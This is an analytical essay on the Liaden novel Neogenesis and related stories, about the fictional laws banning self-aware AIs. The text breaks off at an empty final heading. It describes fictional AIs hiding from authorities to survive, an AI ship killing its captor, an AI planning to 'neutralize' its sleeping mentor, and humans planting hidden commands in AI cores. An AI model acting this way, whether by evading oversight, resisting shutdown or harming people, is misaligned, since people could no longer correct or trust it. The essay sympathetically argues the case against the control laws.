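# Sharon Lee and Steve Miller's Neogenesis and the Legal Standing of Self-Aware AIs

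## The novel, its setting and the law against self-aware machines

*Neogenesis* is a science fiction novel by Sharon Lee and Steve Miller, the twenty-first in their Liaden Universe series. Baen Books released it on 2 January 2018. The series is space opera, with feuding families, trade routes and a good deal of etiquette. It began with *Agent of Change* in 1988, according to the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Lee, Sharon*. Self-aware machines exist in this universe, but human law makes their existence a crime. The books call them logics, independent logics or Complex Logics. A ruling in *Neogenesis* starts to undo this law.

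### The people and the plot

Most of the characters belong to Clan Korval or have business with it. Korval, a family of pilots and traders, has lost its home on the planet Liad and settled on Surebleak, which Publishers Weekly called crime-ridden in its review of *Dragon in Exile*. Korval is a Liaden clan, and Liadens are a branch of humanity with strict manners. Each clan has a head, called a delm, who speaks and decides for all its members. In Lee and Miller's 2011 short story *Intelligent Design*, a delm orders a butler home from a post he has held for years, and the butler goes, close to tears, because he has no right to argue.

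Two other Liaden ideas come up whenever the books discuss what a logic is. Melant'i is a person's role and the conduct it demands, and one person may have several. In that story, Er Thom yos'Galan runs the clan until its heir is old enough. He is an uncle at home and a master trader aboard ship, and he expects far more of his young nephew as a cabin-boy than he did as a foster son. Balance means settling debts and wrongs with a fitting return. When customers in a cousin's rug shop gossip about Er Thom's Terran wife, the boys of the family guess that the cousin has noted it for later.

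Val Con yos'Phelium, the nephew in that story, has grown up by the time of *Neogenesis* and shares the office of delm with his wife, Miri Robertson. He is also a commander in the Scouts, the Liaden exploration service, whose officers enforce and interpret the laws on logics. His half-sister, Theo Waitley, captains the self-aware ship Bechimo and denies that she belongs to the clan. Publishers Weekly's review of *Saltation* describes her as the half-Terran daughter of a Liaden pilot. Tolly Jones is a mentor, a human specially trained to help newly woken logics become stable and sociable. The Lyre Institute, which manufactures people and conditions them to obey its directors, made him. The Uncle is a very old survivor of a previous universe, and many of his projects skirt the law.

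The novel continues two earlier books. In *Alliance of Equals* (2016), Tolly and his companion Hazenthull were sent to a newborn AI with orders, according to Publishers Weekly's review, to save or destroy it as necessary. *The Gathering Edge* (2017) followed Theo and Bechimo. In *Neogenesis*, Theo brings Bechimo to Surebleak, a Scout challenges the ship's right to exist, and Val Con responds with a ruling that gives working logics a place in law. Elsewhere, Tocohl, the "child" of the clan's AI butler, Jeeves, is a captive. Her story and Tolly's meet at Tinsori Light, an ancient self-aware space station that an enemy corrupted long ago. The Uncle and the Lyre Institute each want to reach the station's mind first.

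### The war and the law that came out of it

Hundreds of years before the story opens, two human powers fought each other with enormous AI navies and nearly annihilated themselves. According to the jacket copy of *Neogenesis*, the survivors blamed their tools, destroyed the remaining sentient ships, and passed the Complex Logic Laws.

Tolly gives a fuller history in "Wise Child", a short story that Lee and Miller wrote to support *Alliance of Equals*, according to Baen's *About This Book*. The story also appeared in *Free Stories 2016* (2016), alongside work by Burlison, Spoor and others. Tolly is teaching Disian, a recently woken starship, and Disian asks why nobody moves dying humans into sturdier bodies like hers. He tells her that the military of the time tried transferring officers and technical experts into warships, expecting this to be easier than training an AI. All of them lost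 the ability to think rationally. They could cope with thinking faster, but the ship's senses gave them too much unfamiliar input too quickly, and they had no earlier experience to help them adapt. They died, and the military gave up on transfer. It then woke AIs and trained them as generals and admirals.

The logics of the war were therefore doing what humans had built them to do. Tolly concludes that "we decided to distrust those things we built" when people should have distrusted the builders.

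Disian supposes that people fear ships like her because nobody has told them about Ethics and Protocol, the two modules in her mind that limit what she may do. Tolly points out that an informed person with access to her core could turn Ethics down, take Protocol offline, or plant a command that would force her to act against her will. He adds that an informed person could subvert him too.

The plot of "Wise Child" proves him right on both counts. Two directors of the Lyre Institute hold Disian and Tolly, intending to make the ship obedient and wipe Tolly's personality. Tolly secretly lowers Disian's Ethics setting to one. When the director in the captain's chair announces that she will make the ship kill him, Disian runs 300 milliamps through the chair. Readers will side with Disian, but the scene is also fair evidence for the ban, since a starship killed a human because somebody had secretly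 changed a setting. On this evidence, though, the ban is wrong about the source of the danger, which was a skilled human with access to the ship's core. The Institute had meant to use the same kind of access to enslave her.

The old laws make it a crime to be an independent logic, to manufacture one, or to shelter one. Bechimo is therefore guilty of existing, the yard that built him is guilty of manufacturing him, and Theo, who lives aboard and keeps his secret, is guilty of sheltering him. Clan Korval has broken the law at least twice, by employing a logic as a butler for a generation and by recently approving the "birth" of the butler's child.

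The next novel, *Accepting the Lance*, mentions the penalty in a scene that Baen has put online. Claren Liu, the portmaster of Surebleak, has just read Val Con's ruling and is thinking over the law it displaces. The statute's word for the punishment is "reprogrammed", which Liu considers a euphemism for death.

A human case in the series suggests that Liu's word for reprogramming a ship is accurate, at least when the reprogramming is thorough. The Lyre Institute disciplines its people by what it calls re-education, which erases a mind down to its most basic functions and builds a new person on top. Tolly has gone through it twice. He recovered himself over years after the second time, because the Institute wanted to keep his skills and so had not been thorough. Most of its graduates never recover. A light reprogramming might likewise leave enough of a logic for the old self to grow back,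 but a law against independent logics would presumably require a thorough one, which would leave a ship that still flies but no longer has anyone in it.

### What the law lets through

Robots are legal. In *Intelligent Design*, Master Trader Prael shows off a hovering, three-armed serving machine at a reception on the planet Pomerloo. She boasts that a buyer could program it to dance a jig and recite the Liaden code of conduct at the same time, and adds that it is "all software, of course; nothing to offend the Complex Logic Laws."

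Er Thom objects to having a robot in the house for reasons unrelated to the statute. He tells Prael that a robot cannot sign a contract, that no one would know what its melant'i requires of it, and that no one can be sure it isn't listening for another master. Prael replies that human servants also listen and sell what they hear, and Er Thom answers that this is why one has contracts. His standard for letting something into the house is whether it can bind itself by a promise. A mere program fails that standard and a logic might meet it, but the law allows the program and condemns the logic.

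Prael insists on sending him one of the robots as a gift, and it turns out to carry an attack on his ship's computers. An outlawed logic that the boys have just rescued from a crate stops the attack. Nobody in the story learns who was behind it, so the episode supports only limited conclusions. Still, it illustrates how the statute distinguishes aware machines from unaware ones without considering their capacity for harm.

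### Hiding, and why the law produced it

The logics that survived the purge became wary of humans and stayed out of range of their scans, and a secret network formed to support them. Self-aware ships that live this way are called Free Ships. Hidden yards build new ones, and mentors like Tolly wake them and teach them how to survive.

"Wise Child" shows how the network operates. Tolly believes that Disian came from a yard at Margate, which isn't quite a secret but is seldom discussed. The Carresens, a trading family, had finished her body and were probably waiting for a mentor to wake her when an agent of the Lyre Institute posed as that mentor and stole the ship. Tolly admits that this is guesswork. But when he goes to the yard to ask, he finds Elzen Carresens-Denobli, who had trained for years to be Disian's captain. Elzen comes aboard and asks, without insisting, whether the ship would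 like a captain.

A mentor's work is much like raising a child. Tolly teaches Disian ethics, social custom, documentation, fiction and art. In the story's opening pages, also available from Baen, the directors have him beaten for teaching her art, because they want a ship that simply enjoys obeying. The ban was one of the first things he taught her, so that she would understand why she must protect herself from bounty hunters. She will also need a crew who won't sell her to them. At the end he signs her log, declaring her "fully sentient and able", which would be evidence for the prosecution in any port that enforces the ban.

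The theft suggests that the ban also made it hard for self-aware ships and their builders to seek legal help. The Carresens lost a new ship and apparently did nothing about it for five years. They probably had few options, since reporting the crime would have meant confessing that they had manufactured a logic. Disian could hardly appeal to a court against her kidnappers, and the Institute could treat her as property because she had no better standing in law.

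The offence of being a logic is stranger than the bans on making and sheltering one, which work like ordinary prohibitions because a yard can stop building logics and a captain can refuse to fly with one. A logic can comply only by giving up its own mind, either by surrendering to face reprogramming or by destroying itself. In the jacket copy's ironic account, the Free Ships and the other AIs "strangely" did neither. According to Simon & Schuster's paperback copy, *not all* of them obeyed orders to self-destruct, which implies that some did. A scene in *Intelligent Design* fits this second version. Commander Roderick Spode, the last member of a commission charged with disposing of a war's surviving machines, presses one of them to make its decision and tells it that the others have all chosen the same end. The story never names the war, though it is natural to take it for this one.

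If some logics obeyed the law and others didn't, those that put human orders above their own survival died early. The survivors were willing to break the law and good at not getting caught, and their mentors then taught every new ship to do the same. This is an inference from the set-up, and the jacket copy mentions only the wariness. But it is a bad result for a safety measure, since such a law removes the machines that a frightened public would most want to keep. A logic that has harmed nobody also faces the same sentence as one that has killed, so the law does not explain why Disian is gentle. Her gentleness comes mostly from her upbringing, and also from a high Ethics setting that she later chooses together with Tolly.

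A defender of the laws could answer that they were aimed at humans. If the yards stopped building logics, the problem would shrink, though slowly, because a logic can live for hundreds of years. Two of the three offences can reasonably be read this way, and the approach might have worked, but the yards went on building where nobody could inspect them.

Enforcement suffered too. Liu had never thought the Complex Logic Laws were humanity's best work, but she took comfort in being unlikely to have to apply them. She reasoned that AIs aren't stupid and would hardly draw attention to themselves by entering a well-regulated port like hers. She was probably right, which means the most careful officials were the least likely to meet an AI and form their own opinion of one.

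### How readers received the book

The unnamed reviewer for Publishers Weekly (2018) praised the novel as an intelligent space opera of manners, honour and clever repartee in which violence is rarely the answer, and found the progress on its many plot threads thoroughly satisfying for returning fans. The reviewer also warned that the story leans heavily on earlier volumes and that "new readers will be lost". The warning is fair, because a reader who starts here meets the ban, the butler's child and the ancient station with very little preparation. The reviewer mentioned the intelligent ship, the newborn AI and the dangerous station, but not the law that makes them criminals. Few signed reviews or author interviews address the question of the logics, so most of the discussion comes from fans.

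Much of the reader discussion of the novel is on Sharon Lee's blog, where her post *Spoiler Thread for Neogenesis* invited people who had bought the advance electronic edition to talk freely. The thread drew 74 responses. Commenters took more delight in the family reunions than in the legal questions, and one long-standing fan shared the worry about newcomers. A few discussed the machines. One cheered when Theo exposed the hypocrisy of the Scout who was arguing against her. Another asked whether Val Con would have ruled differently if Theo had described her mental bond with Bechimo as a marriage. A third felt sorry even for the mad station, because "it was trying so very hard".

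One commenter also linked the title, which means the regrowth of a lost or injured part, to the repairs at Tinsori Light, the status of AIs after the ruling and, more loosely, some cases of genetic material that could be used to rebuild the old universe's army. This reading fits the station well but the AIs less well, because regrowth implies that they once had what the ruling gives them. They commanded fleets before the ban, but nothing in Tolly's account of the war suggests that they ever had rights.

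## How Jeeves and Admiral Bunter lived under the ban

Jeeves, the butler, and Admiral Bunter, the newborn AI of *Alliance of Equals*, lived under the same law, but Jeeves was luckier. Humans made both of them to defend something, and both ended up alone in failing hardware. A family found Jeeves, tested him and took him in, while Admiral Bunter's maker flew away.

### The machine in the crate

Lee and Miller tell much of *Intelligent Design* from Jeeves's point of view, before he has that name. He is one of the Independent Armed Military Modules, self-aware units left over from a war, and Commander Spode must make sure that none survives. Spode has overrides that would let him do this at once. Instead he talks with Jeeves in a simulated sitting room and leaves exercises and rewritten protocols for Jeeves to install. Spode implies that honour requires this, and both understand that the alternative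 is destruction. Jeeves does not want to die. He remembers finally taking some action and feeling at peace afterwards, but he no longer knows what he did.

He wakes hundreds of years later inside a signal-deadening wrap, with his batteries running down. A stored message offers him a choice between suicide and a call for help, which would bring his death sooner if nobody came. He could also do nothing and fade. He calls for help because only that option gives him any hope.

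Val Con, on his first voyage as a cabin-boy, sometimes gets hunches so strong that ignoring them makes him ill. One leads him through a warehouse on Pomerloo to a crate someone has been using as a desk chair. According to its tag, it holds an environmental unit from the estate of R. Spode, auction lot 42. Despite his arguments, Spode apparently never used the overrides on this module and still owned it when he died. The story leaves his reasons open. Val Con and his foster-brother Shan take the crate aboard the family's trade ship, *Dutiful Passage*, and connect it to power.

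### Spode's argument about souls

Spode accepted that the modules were sentient. He denied that they had souls, and his reasoning ran roughly like this:

1. To have a soul, a being must have an identity, a self.
2. Software can too easily alter the self of a machine.
3. A machine therefore has no self of the kind that a soul requires, and so it has no soul.

Step 3 doesn't follow from step 2, because a thing can be easy to change and still exist. Spode needs a further premise, that a real self must be able to resist rewriting from outside. Humans in this universe fail that test, since the Lyre Institute rewrites them as a form of discipline. By Spode's standard, Tolly Jones has no soul either, a conclusion Spode presumably would not have wanted.

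Jeeves's own behaviour also counts against the argument, because he keeps track of the edits made to him and minds them. Spode removed his ability to plot trajectories but left him the memory of having had it. Jeeves notices the gap and attributes it to petty cruelty. Once he has mathematics texts to work from, he builds a trajectory chart again and wonders what Spode would have thought.

Spode could reply that Jeeves minds only the edits he can detect. Jeeves has lost his name and the memory of his last decision, and a skilled intruder might have taken or planted other things without leaving a trace. This is a serious problem for anyone deciding whether to let him live near children, because he may be honest and still not know whether someone has altered his mind. It doesn't save the argument about souls, though, since people can't list what they have forgotten either.

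### The attack on the ship

The boys are fairly careful. Shan suspects that the unit is contraband, and they connect it only to the ship's library. Soon afterwards, something in the workroom where Jeeves sits tries to force its way into the navigation computer and the main data bank. Val Con gets there first and asks Jeeves what data he has touched. Jeeves answers instantly, and Val Con warns him that such quick answers sound like lies. Val Con himself tends to bow too quickly, and has to count so that nobody thinks he is mocking them.

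Then Er Thom arrives. He reasons that Jeeves, the only working logic in the room, must be involved, "whether you have been allowed to recall it or not". Spode's premise has become a practical suspicion, and it terrifies Jeeves because he can't rule it out. He has searched every file he can reach, but he can't know what someone might have hidden from him. He says he hopes Er Thom will destroy him if he was complicit, because he owes Val Con his life and won't repay that debt by endangering Val Con.

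Er Thom tells him that he likes the answer and adds, "Which you intend, of course." A hostile machine would have had good reason to say the same thing, so the words alone prove little, although Er Thom could have acted on them.

The attack resumes while Er Thom is there. Jeeves splits his attention among several copies of himself, easily crosses the ship's firewalls, and extracts the command codes, which he uses to dismantle a data-bomb. He handles the fight badly because he expects the attacker to be another mind like his own. The attacker is Master Trader Prael's gift robot, which had let itself out of its crate, plugged itself into the ship's data line, and hurried back to seal itself in as Val Con came down the hall.

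The rescue shouldn't entirely reassure Er Thom. To save the ship, Jeeves entered the main data bank without permission, which is what Er Thom had suspected him of doing. The recordings that clear Jeeves are his own, and the only evidence that doesn't depend on his word is the robot, which Er Thom has taken to pieces on the workbench. Er Thom's response suits these doubts fairly well. He thanks Jeeves, then promises him tests, conversations and analysis, and a clean, quick destruction if they show him to be a threat to Val Con or to any ship. If they don't, he says, "we shall see."

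### A certificate and a contract

The tests are long interviews. Er Thom talks with Jeeves to learn "the temper of his soul", so Spode's question is no longer open in the narration by this point. Scout Commander Ivdra sen'Lora also talks with him and certifies that he is sentient. Jeeves then agrees to hire himself out as butler at the yos'Galan house on Liad, replacing Ban Del pak'Ora, whose delm had ordered him home. He prepares by studying pak'Ora's records, lists of the clan's alliances and the works of a long-ago Terran, evidently P. G. Wodehouse. Jeeves had no name when he left Spode, but he has one ready when Er Thom's wife, Anne, asks for it.

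Er Thom objects that robots cannot sign a contract and may be serving another master, as Prael's gift evidently was. Jeeves's signature answers both objections, because he understands that selling the family's secrets would break the contract. He could still betray them, but a human butler offers no stronger guarantee. Jeeves is safer in one respect, since he has no delm who could call him home. Pak'Ora had a contract too, and his new delm cancelled it by letter, out of spite towards Er Thom's Terran wife.

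It is harder to judge whether the bargain was fair to him. He seems glad of it, and he had sworn to serve whoever answered his call for as long as he could, before he knew who that was. But outside the house he was a criminal, and he had just come through an inquiry that could have ended in his death. He had little room to negotiate, and he could hardly have sued the family if it had treated him badly.

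The certificate is odder than the contract because Scouts enforce the ban, so a Scout Commander's finding that Jeeves is sentient amounts to official proof of his crime. Lee and Miller don't explain this. Perhaps sen'Lora used discretion and stopped once satisfied that this logic was safe. Or perhaps the Scouts needed a formal test to tell an illegal logic from a clever program, and Er Thom used that test to help Jeeves instead of to prosecute him. Either way, a finding that could have condemned Jeeves at a strict port helped him get a job in a private house because he had Korval's backing.

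### The making of Admiral Bunter

Admiral Bunter had no such patron at first. In *Dragon Ship* (Lee and Miller, 2012), Theo Waitley runs a trade route for Korval, decides whether to commit herself to her self-aware ship, and tries to rescue hundreds of stranded pilots and crew. She also creates Admiral Bunter. According to LisCarey, a reviewer on LibraryThing, Theo created him in an emergency, to protect a space station, and housed him in seven outdated and decaying ships. He received no mentoring or socialization. Wanda Pedersen, on Goodreads, writes that Theo "helped" to create him, and Theo's most likely partner was Bechimo.

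Admiral Bunter's name, like Jeeves's, is a playful reference to a fictional manservant, in his case Lord Peter Wimsey's in the novels by Dorothy L. Sayers. A commenter on Lee's blog wondered whether all the AI admirals were named after fictional English butlers.

Theo then left him. Kathy Martin, another reviewer on Goodreads, describes him as "created and abandoned" at Jemiatha's Jumble Stop. The people on the station he was supposed to guard came to see him as a major threat and, according to LisCarey, had some reason to. In Baen's *Admiral Bunter*, a sample chapter of *Neogenesis*, the Admiral himself later reflects that without help he might have lost his reason and destroyed the station with everyone in it. Tolly describes his condition as loneliness, creeping dementia and certain death.

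### Seven on a scale of twelve

Korval sent Tolly, Hazenthull and Jeeves's child, Tocohl, to help. A second mentor, Inkirani Yo, worked with them. They moved the Admiral out of his failing ships and into a stable home, then began his education. Part of this was ordinary teaching, and part involved the setting of his Ethics module. In a logic, this setting runs up to twelve, and the Admiral's was at five.

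The mentors argued over how high to set it and asked Tocohl, who had personal experience of such things. Setting it too high would produce a saint, who wouldn't last long in the back lanes of space, but setting it too low would let a pirate loose. They wanted someone flexible enough to survive who wouldn't commit random murder, and they settled on seven. Tolly made the change and locked it.

Tolly expects the Admiral to travel the back lanes because most people consider him an abomination. So the ban seems to have affected the number. A ship that could use well-run ports and call on the authorities for protection might have managed with an eight or a nine. This inference is small, but awkward for anyone who defends the Complex Logic Laws on grounds of safety.

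### Whom can the Admiral trust?

Inki, as the others call her, was secretly working under orders from the Lyre Institute, which had made her as it made Tolly. During the rescue she opened the Admiral's core and planted three mandates, commands that he had to obey whatever he wished:

- He must treat every order from Inki as a further mandate.
- He must take Tolly to the Institute's directors at Nostrilia and collect the bounty on him.
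- He must then go into orbit at Jonigrey and wait for her.

She also turned his Ethics setting down to three and wiped the log. In Baen's *Ahab-Esais*, a chapter set on her ship, she describes the bounty as start-up money for a new trade ship and admits that getting the Admiral to agree took "some persuasion".

The Admiral, who fully understands the risks, asks Tolly, a prisoner aboard, to go into his core and undo all this. Tolly puts Ethics back to seven. He then finds the command to accept all of Inki's orders, in a stretch of code slightly denser than the rest that anchors the other two mandates, and undoes it. Tolly thinks the command breaks the antislavery laws, because Inki wanted to control a thinking person, not just a ship with a good computer. If he is right, the law in this universe protects Admiral Bunter from enslavement even though it bans his existence.

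Tolly does the work believing that the Admiral is more than eighty percent likely to kill him for it. A higher Ethics setting wouldn't save him, because he has just shown that he can get into the Admiral's systems, and under the module, killing in defence of one's own life, liberty or integrity is entirely ethical.

Afterwards the Admiral tests himself. He sets a course for Nostrilia and then changes it, and nothing stops him, but he isn't convinced. His Protocol module reports that the log shows no new mandates, and he points out that the log showed none when Inki's were in force. His Tactics module suggests that Tolly may have planted one to take effect later. A good enough mentor could have anticipated any check he runs. Er Thom faced much the same problem in the workroom, though there a human was judging a machine.

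The Admiral considers a permanent rule against carrying humans but decides against it, partly because humans fascinate him and partly because he needs to study them to stay safe. He still concludes that Tolly must be "neutralized", and that it would be kindest to do it while Tolly sleeps. Tolly survives whatever the Admiral does next, since, according to Publishers Weekly, he goes on to contend with the station at Tinsori Light.

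Er Thom put off any destruction until the test results were in, whereas the Admiral was ready to act on a possibility. But Er Thom could ask a Scout Commander for a second opinion. The Admiral could consult only the man he suspected, and the last mentor he had trusted had enslaved him.

### What Theo owed him

In *Neogenesis*, according to a commenter on Lee's blog, Jeeves scolds Theo for her treatment of Admiral Bunter while Bechimo listens with some anxiety. Jeeves has good reason to feel strongly about it. His own makers gave him a mind because it was convenient in a war, and they wanted him gone when the war ended. He has since become a careful maker himself. In Baen's *Ahab-Esais*, a later chapter with the same title as Inki's, readers learn that he hid an emergency repair program inside Tocohl.

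Theo has a reasonable defence. She was protecting a station with the ships she had, and the law left her no public authority to ask for help. Without her, Admiral Bunter would not exist. When he weighs up humans, he acknowledges that they put him in a terrible position, but that without them "he would not have been born". Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. It is hard to say that an act wronged someone if he would otherwise never have existed and is, on the whole, glad that he does.

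The emergency is a good defence for making Admiral Bunter, but a much weaker one for leaving him. It excuses haste and bad hardware for about as long as it lasts. After that the Admiral was a lonely new mind in seven rotting hulls, and Theo's duty to him was much like anyone's duty to a child they hadn't planned. He had a claim to care even if he was glad to exist, and she could have stayed until a mentor came.

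She also owed something to the station. In a line from *Alliance of Equals* that a Goodreads reviewer quoted, Tolly knows what he owes his student and also "what was due to the universe, and to biologic life". Those debts can conflict, so Korval's team had orders to save the Admiral or destroy him. Jeeves had accepted similar terms for himself, but he would have died for his own part in an attack, even an unknowing one, while the Admiral would have died because somebody else had built him badly and left. That seems a strong reason to try everything else first, as the team did.

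Theo's haste had serious consequences for the rescuers. Inki used the Admiral to send Tolly towards the Lyre Institute and kept Tocohl for herself.

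## Tocohl's captivity and the danger at Tinsori Light

Tocohl is the child Jeeves built, and she calls him her father. She has a graceful white body that floats a few inches above the deck, and she commands Tarigan, a ship Jeeves once tuned for his own use. Korval's delm has "Seen" her, meaning the clan recognises her as one of its own. The delm also gave her the job of sorting out Admiral Bunter, and her sense of duty about that job leads to her capture.

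### Six days in the dark

Once the Admiral is safe, Inki asks Tocohl to help her investigate a rumour that a very old logic is waking up. Tocohl is interested, but she owes her base a report and must see her crew home, so she offers to meet Inki later. Inki won't wait. In the chapter Baen has posted, she moves closer, as if to embrace a friend, and takes Tocohl off-line. Tocohl had believed this impossible because she has triple backups against hackers, but they evidently don't protect her from Inki, who is a mentor.

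Inki still can't rewrite Tocohl, because deep changes need Tocohl's access codes. Inki has to make her want to hand them over, and explains the method to her. She will cut Tocohl off from every system and sense, wake her now and then to hear a single voice, and return her to isolation until she fears the pain more than she wants her freedom. By then Tocohl will love Inki and give up the codes willingly. Inki will then lock the new feelings in place and delete the memory of how they arose. A voice box wired into Tocohl speaks all her thoughts aloud, so she can't plan in private.

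Isolation harms humans too, but a human in a dark cell can still feel a pulse and tell which way is down. Tocohl has no such sensations when she is disconnected. Lee and Miller describe her as made of systems that gather, process and support, and she normally hears them working together as a kind of music. Disconnecting her therefore removes parts of her as well as her view of the world. After the first period of silence, she is alarmed but lucid. After the second, she asks how she can still exist. After the third, she can barely form a sentence, all input hurts, and she warns Inki that she will go mad and become a danger.

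By then Tocohl is also telling Inki that she loves her and wants only to serve. Inki asks for the codes as proof, and the voice box shrieks "No!" before Tocohl has decided to say anything. Inki, who seems to be crying, forgives her for lying and sends her back into the silence.

The first three spells last 29.35, 43.6 and 68.7 hours. After 2.35 hours of the fourth, the total reaches 144 of the last 150 hours, and something that Jeeves hid inside Tocohl activates.

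### Consent to repair

The safeguard is a fragment of Jeeves that speaks in his voice. He had sensibly concealed it even from Tocohl, since the voice box can't reveal what she doesn't know. She accepts the fragment's offer of a deep scan, and an hour and a half later she reads that whole sectors are in ruins. The fragment then offers recalibration, a repair that would also change her, and she refuses.

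When the fragment asks why she refuses the repair, Tocohl replies that she might consider it in a stable place, with a mentor and backup systems. Here, she says, it would only make her last longer before the silence destroyed her. The fragment apologises for being inept and opens a door in her mind onto a "war bridge", a hidden set of systems that will keep her company and let her fight. She asks whether recalibration will alter her, and accepts when the fragment answers "Somewhat" but says it will not edit any of her memories.

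Tocohl's consent to repair is open to doubt because she is injured, imprisoned and about to lose her mind. But the pressure on her comes from Inki, not from the person offering the repair. Similarly, a surgeon who offers to treat a knife wound hasn't forced the patient into surgery, even if she has little choice. Tocohl also knows more the second time she answers. Her competence is harder to defend, because the scan that shows why she needs repair also shows damage to the mind that has to agree to it. Still, her reasons for refusing are good.

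Inki wants a kind of consent too. She needs Tocohl to give up the codes willingly, and once the change is permanent, Tocohl will feel that she chose it. Willing agreement therefore can't be the whole test, and what happens after a refusal matters more. When Tocohl refuses Inki, Tocohl goes back into the silence. When she refuses Jeeves's fragment, it listens to her reason and makes a better offer. Inki also means to erase the evidence of how she got Tocohl to agree, while the fragment leaves Tocohl a log of every change.

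Tocohl trusts Jeeves to do what is ethical, and the narration in the chapter from Baen adds that "it was not possible for her to doubt it". This makes the scene harder to defend, because if Jeeves built her that way, he is partly responsible for her agreement. Her first refusal is the best answer to this worry, since a mind that could only agree with him would have agreed at once.

The other difficulty is that Jeeves had also prepared for the case where she was beyond repair. Before the scan, Tocohl reflects that he does not let mad AIs loose on a vulnerable universe and would do whatever was necessary. Lee and Miller don't say what that would be, but the natural reading is that he would have destroyed her, or rewritten her so thoroughly that it amounted to destroying her. Her right to refuse probably held only while she was sane enough to be safe. She believes she would want this herself,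 much as people leave instructions for their own last illness. But people write those instructions while they are well, and Tocohl learned of the safeguard only after she had been damaged.

She is finally persuaded because she will remember the change. The fragment tells her that logics need their history to make good decisions, and she concludes that a change she can remember counts as growth. Disian reaches a similar view in "Wise Child", the story in the anthology by Burlison and colleagues. After Disian kills the director, Tolly offers to wipe the death from her memory. She refuses because someone who can't bear the pain of her own actions would be a poor guardian for a crew.

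Memory can't be all that matters. If Inki had left every memory alone and changed only whom Tocohl loved, Tocohl would still have lost something she had fought to keep. But a logic who remembers how she used to be can at least notice the change and object to it.

Afterwards Tocohl finds new ethical protocols throughout her core. They feel tight, "like bonds", but she corrects herself and calls them armour. That comparison makes some sense, because Inki wanted a tool, and it should be harder to make a tool of someone whose ethics run through everything she does. Tocohl is also far better armed now and probably needs firmer limits. But she might have approved of the protocols whether or not they were good for her, so her conduct is better evidence of whether they are than her feelings.

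Tocohl's conduct is mixed. She takes over the ship, has its workbench remove the voice box, and lets Inki wash and eat breakfast before confronting her. She allows herself one microsecond of anger, then follows the "cold course" her new tactical software suggests, to keep Inki close and use her until she is no longer needed. Tocohl deserves credit for sparing a helpless enemy, but the reasons she gives herself are all tactical. She had felt some affection for Inki before her capture. The repair may have made her colder, although six days of torture could also explain the change.

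### Inki was made too

The Lyre Institute bred Inki for intelligence and endurance and broke her by the method she has just used on Tocohl. She mentioned this during the second waking, apparently as a comfort, since she had survived it. When Tocohl asks for the truth, Inki says she will probably tell it, but the wrong question could trigger her training and make her say something false that would seem true to both of them.

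She is a counterexample to Commander Spode's argument that a mind open to rewriting has no self. The directors have rewritten her, yet she still has a self that holds opinions. She is bitter about the errands they give her and ashamed of what she did to Tocohl. She also thinks that, if the choice were hers, she would kill Tolly rather than return him to the directors' mercy.

How easily someone can rewrite a mind seems to depend largely on who has access to it. A defender of Spode could reply that rewriting a human is slow and unreliable, while rewriting a logic is instant. Jeeves's safeguard, which changed Tocohl within hours, gives this some support. But Inki, a skilled mentor with complete control of her prisoner, made no progress in six days because she lacked the codes. The Institute had no such trouble with Inki, since humans have no access codes to withhold. The techniques also work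 on both kinds of mind. According to "Wise Child", Tolly broke out of the Institute's control by using a mentor's methods on himself.

The directors already hold something like Spode's view, and they apply it to people. Inki says they don't credit their graduates with honour, "being made things". They give their creations numbers instead of names, and when Tolly refers to himself as Thirteen-Sixty-Two, Disian cries out for him to stop. In Baen's *Lyre Institute for Exceptional Children*, a short scene from the sequel *Salvage Right* (2023), a director remarks that "four-twenty-three has failed", probably meaning Inki. His calm surprises his colleague, but only because the loss will hamper the Institute's future projects. In Baen's text of "Wise Child", Disian knows that the Institute expects to take possession of her "body and mind".

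The conditioning excuses some of what Inki does. The directors had commanded her to send Tolly back and to find the old logic, and she could not disobey. But they did not know Tocohl existed and had not told Inki to kidnap her. Inki admits that plan was her own. In private she tries to blame the directors in part, for sending her into danger without help, but Tocohl had offered to help once her mission was over.

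Tocohl and Inki become partners anyway. Inki points out that if Tocohl removes her, the directors will send another agent, and that the old logic will be safe only under Korval's protection. This is an odd argument for an agent of the directors to make, and perhaps Inki, who can't disobey her orders, is deliberately choosing an ally who will stop her from completing them. Lee and Miller leave this open, and Tocohl can't tell from Inki's pulse whether it is true.

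### The station and its keepers

The old logic is Tinsori Light. Lee and Miller had written about it before in "The Space at Tinsori Light", which Author Wars lists under 2011 as part of a 77-page pamphlet. Several commenters on Lee's blog said that *Neogenesis* finally showed them where that story fitted. As they understand it, the Uncle built the station in the old universe, and the Enemy, whom the books call the sheriekas, stole it and used it for their own purposes.

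*Salvage Right* opens after the old station's mind has died, and much of its new information about the Light comes from the memories of the two people who lived there. Lorith was one of three holy warriors whose order sent them to keep the Light from mischief. Of the other two, one died in the passage to this universe, and one flew off to find out where they were and never came back. Jen Sin yos'Phelium, a Korval pilot, arrived about two hundred years before the novel's events, when his ship needed repairs.

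The repairs were a trap, or at least worked as one. In Baen's *What Has Gone Before*, Jen Sin's ship is "compromised", and he thinks that he, as its pilot, is no less of a risk, so he can't let either go home. He uses one of the station's machines to make a copy of himself, and the copy flies the ship away and destroys it. His delm learns from a coded message that neither ship nor pilot will return. Jen Sin stays behind to help Lorith guard the universe against the station.

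The Light treated them as slaves. In Baen's *Tinsori Light*, an early chapter of *Salvage Right*, they take an inventory of the station. In the hydroponics bay they find fused controls, a half-melted cleaning robot and the shadow of a leaping man burned into the wall. The station had killed the teams that others sent to evaluate it, and it killed its keepers too. In Baen's later chapter of the same title, Jen Sin dreams of being shot for suggesting that he stay awake to finish a repair. In another dream he gets six steps from the door of the station's core before he hears the weapon click.

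The Light needed their knowledge, so it rebuilt them each time. One machine copied the body, and crystal beads in the hair recorded the memories. Jen Sin has lost count of how often this happened. When he learns how the machines work, in a third chapter from Baen's *Tinsori Light*, he asks whether he is himself in any way. Tolly thinks Jen Sin couldn't be quite the man who landed there, partly because of the copying and partly because that man hadn't yet decided to stay. "People change," Tolly says. Tocohl had reasoned about her own repair in much the same way.

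The damage to the keepers outlasts the Light. Lorith attacks Jen Sin with a knife when he proposes to destroy the copying machines. A commenter in *salvage right spoiler space* (2023) believes that the Light had subverted her. Tolly, who witnesses the attack, thinks she was only half trying. The Uncle's sister, Seignur Veeoni, brings Lorith down with a tranquilliser dart and lets Jen Sin think Lorith is dead, so that he will agree to keep the machines and revive her. He agrees at once, but his consent means very little by the standard that Jeeves's fragment set with Tocohl.

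### Who wanted the Light, and how it ended

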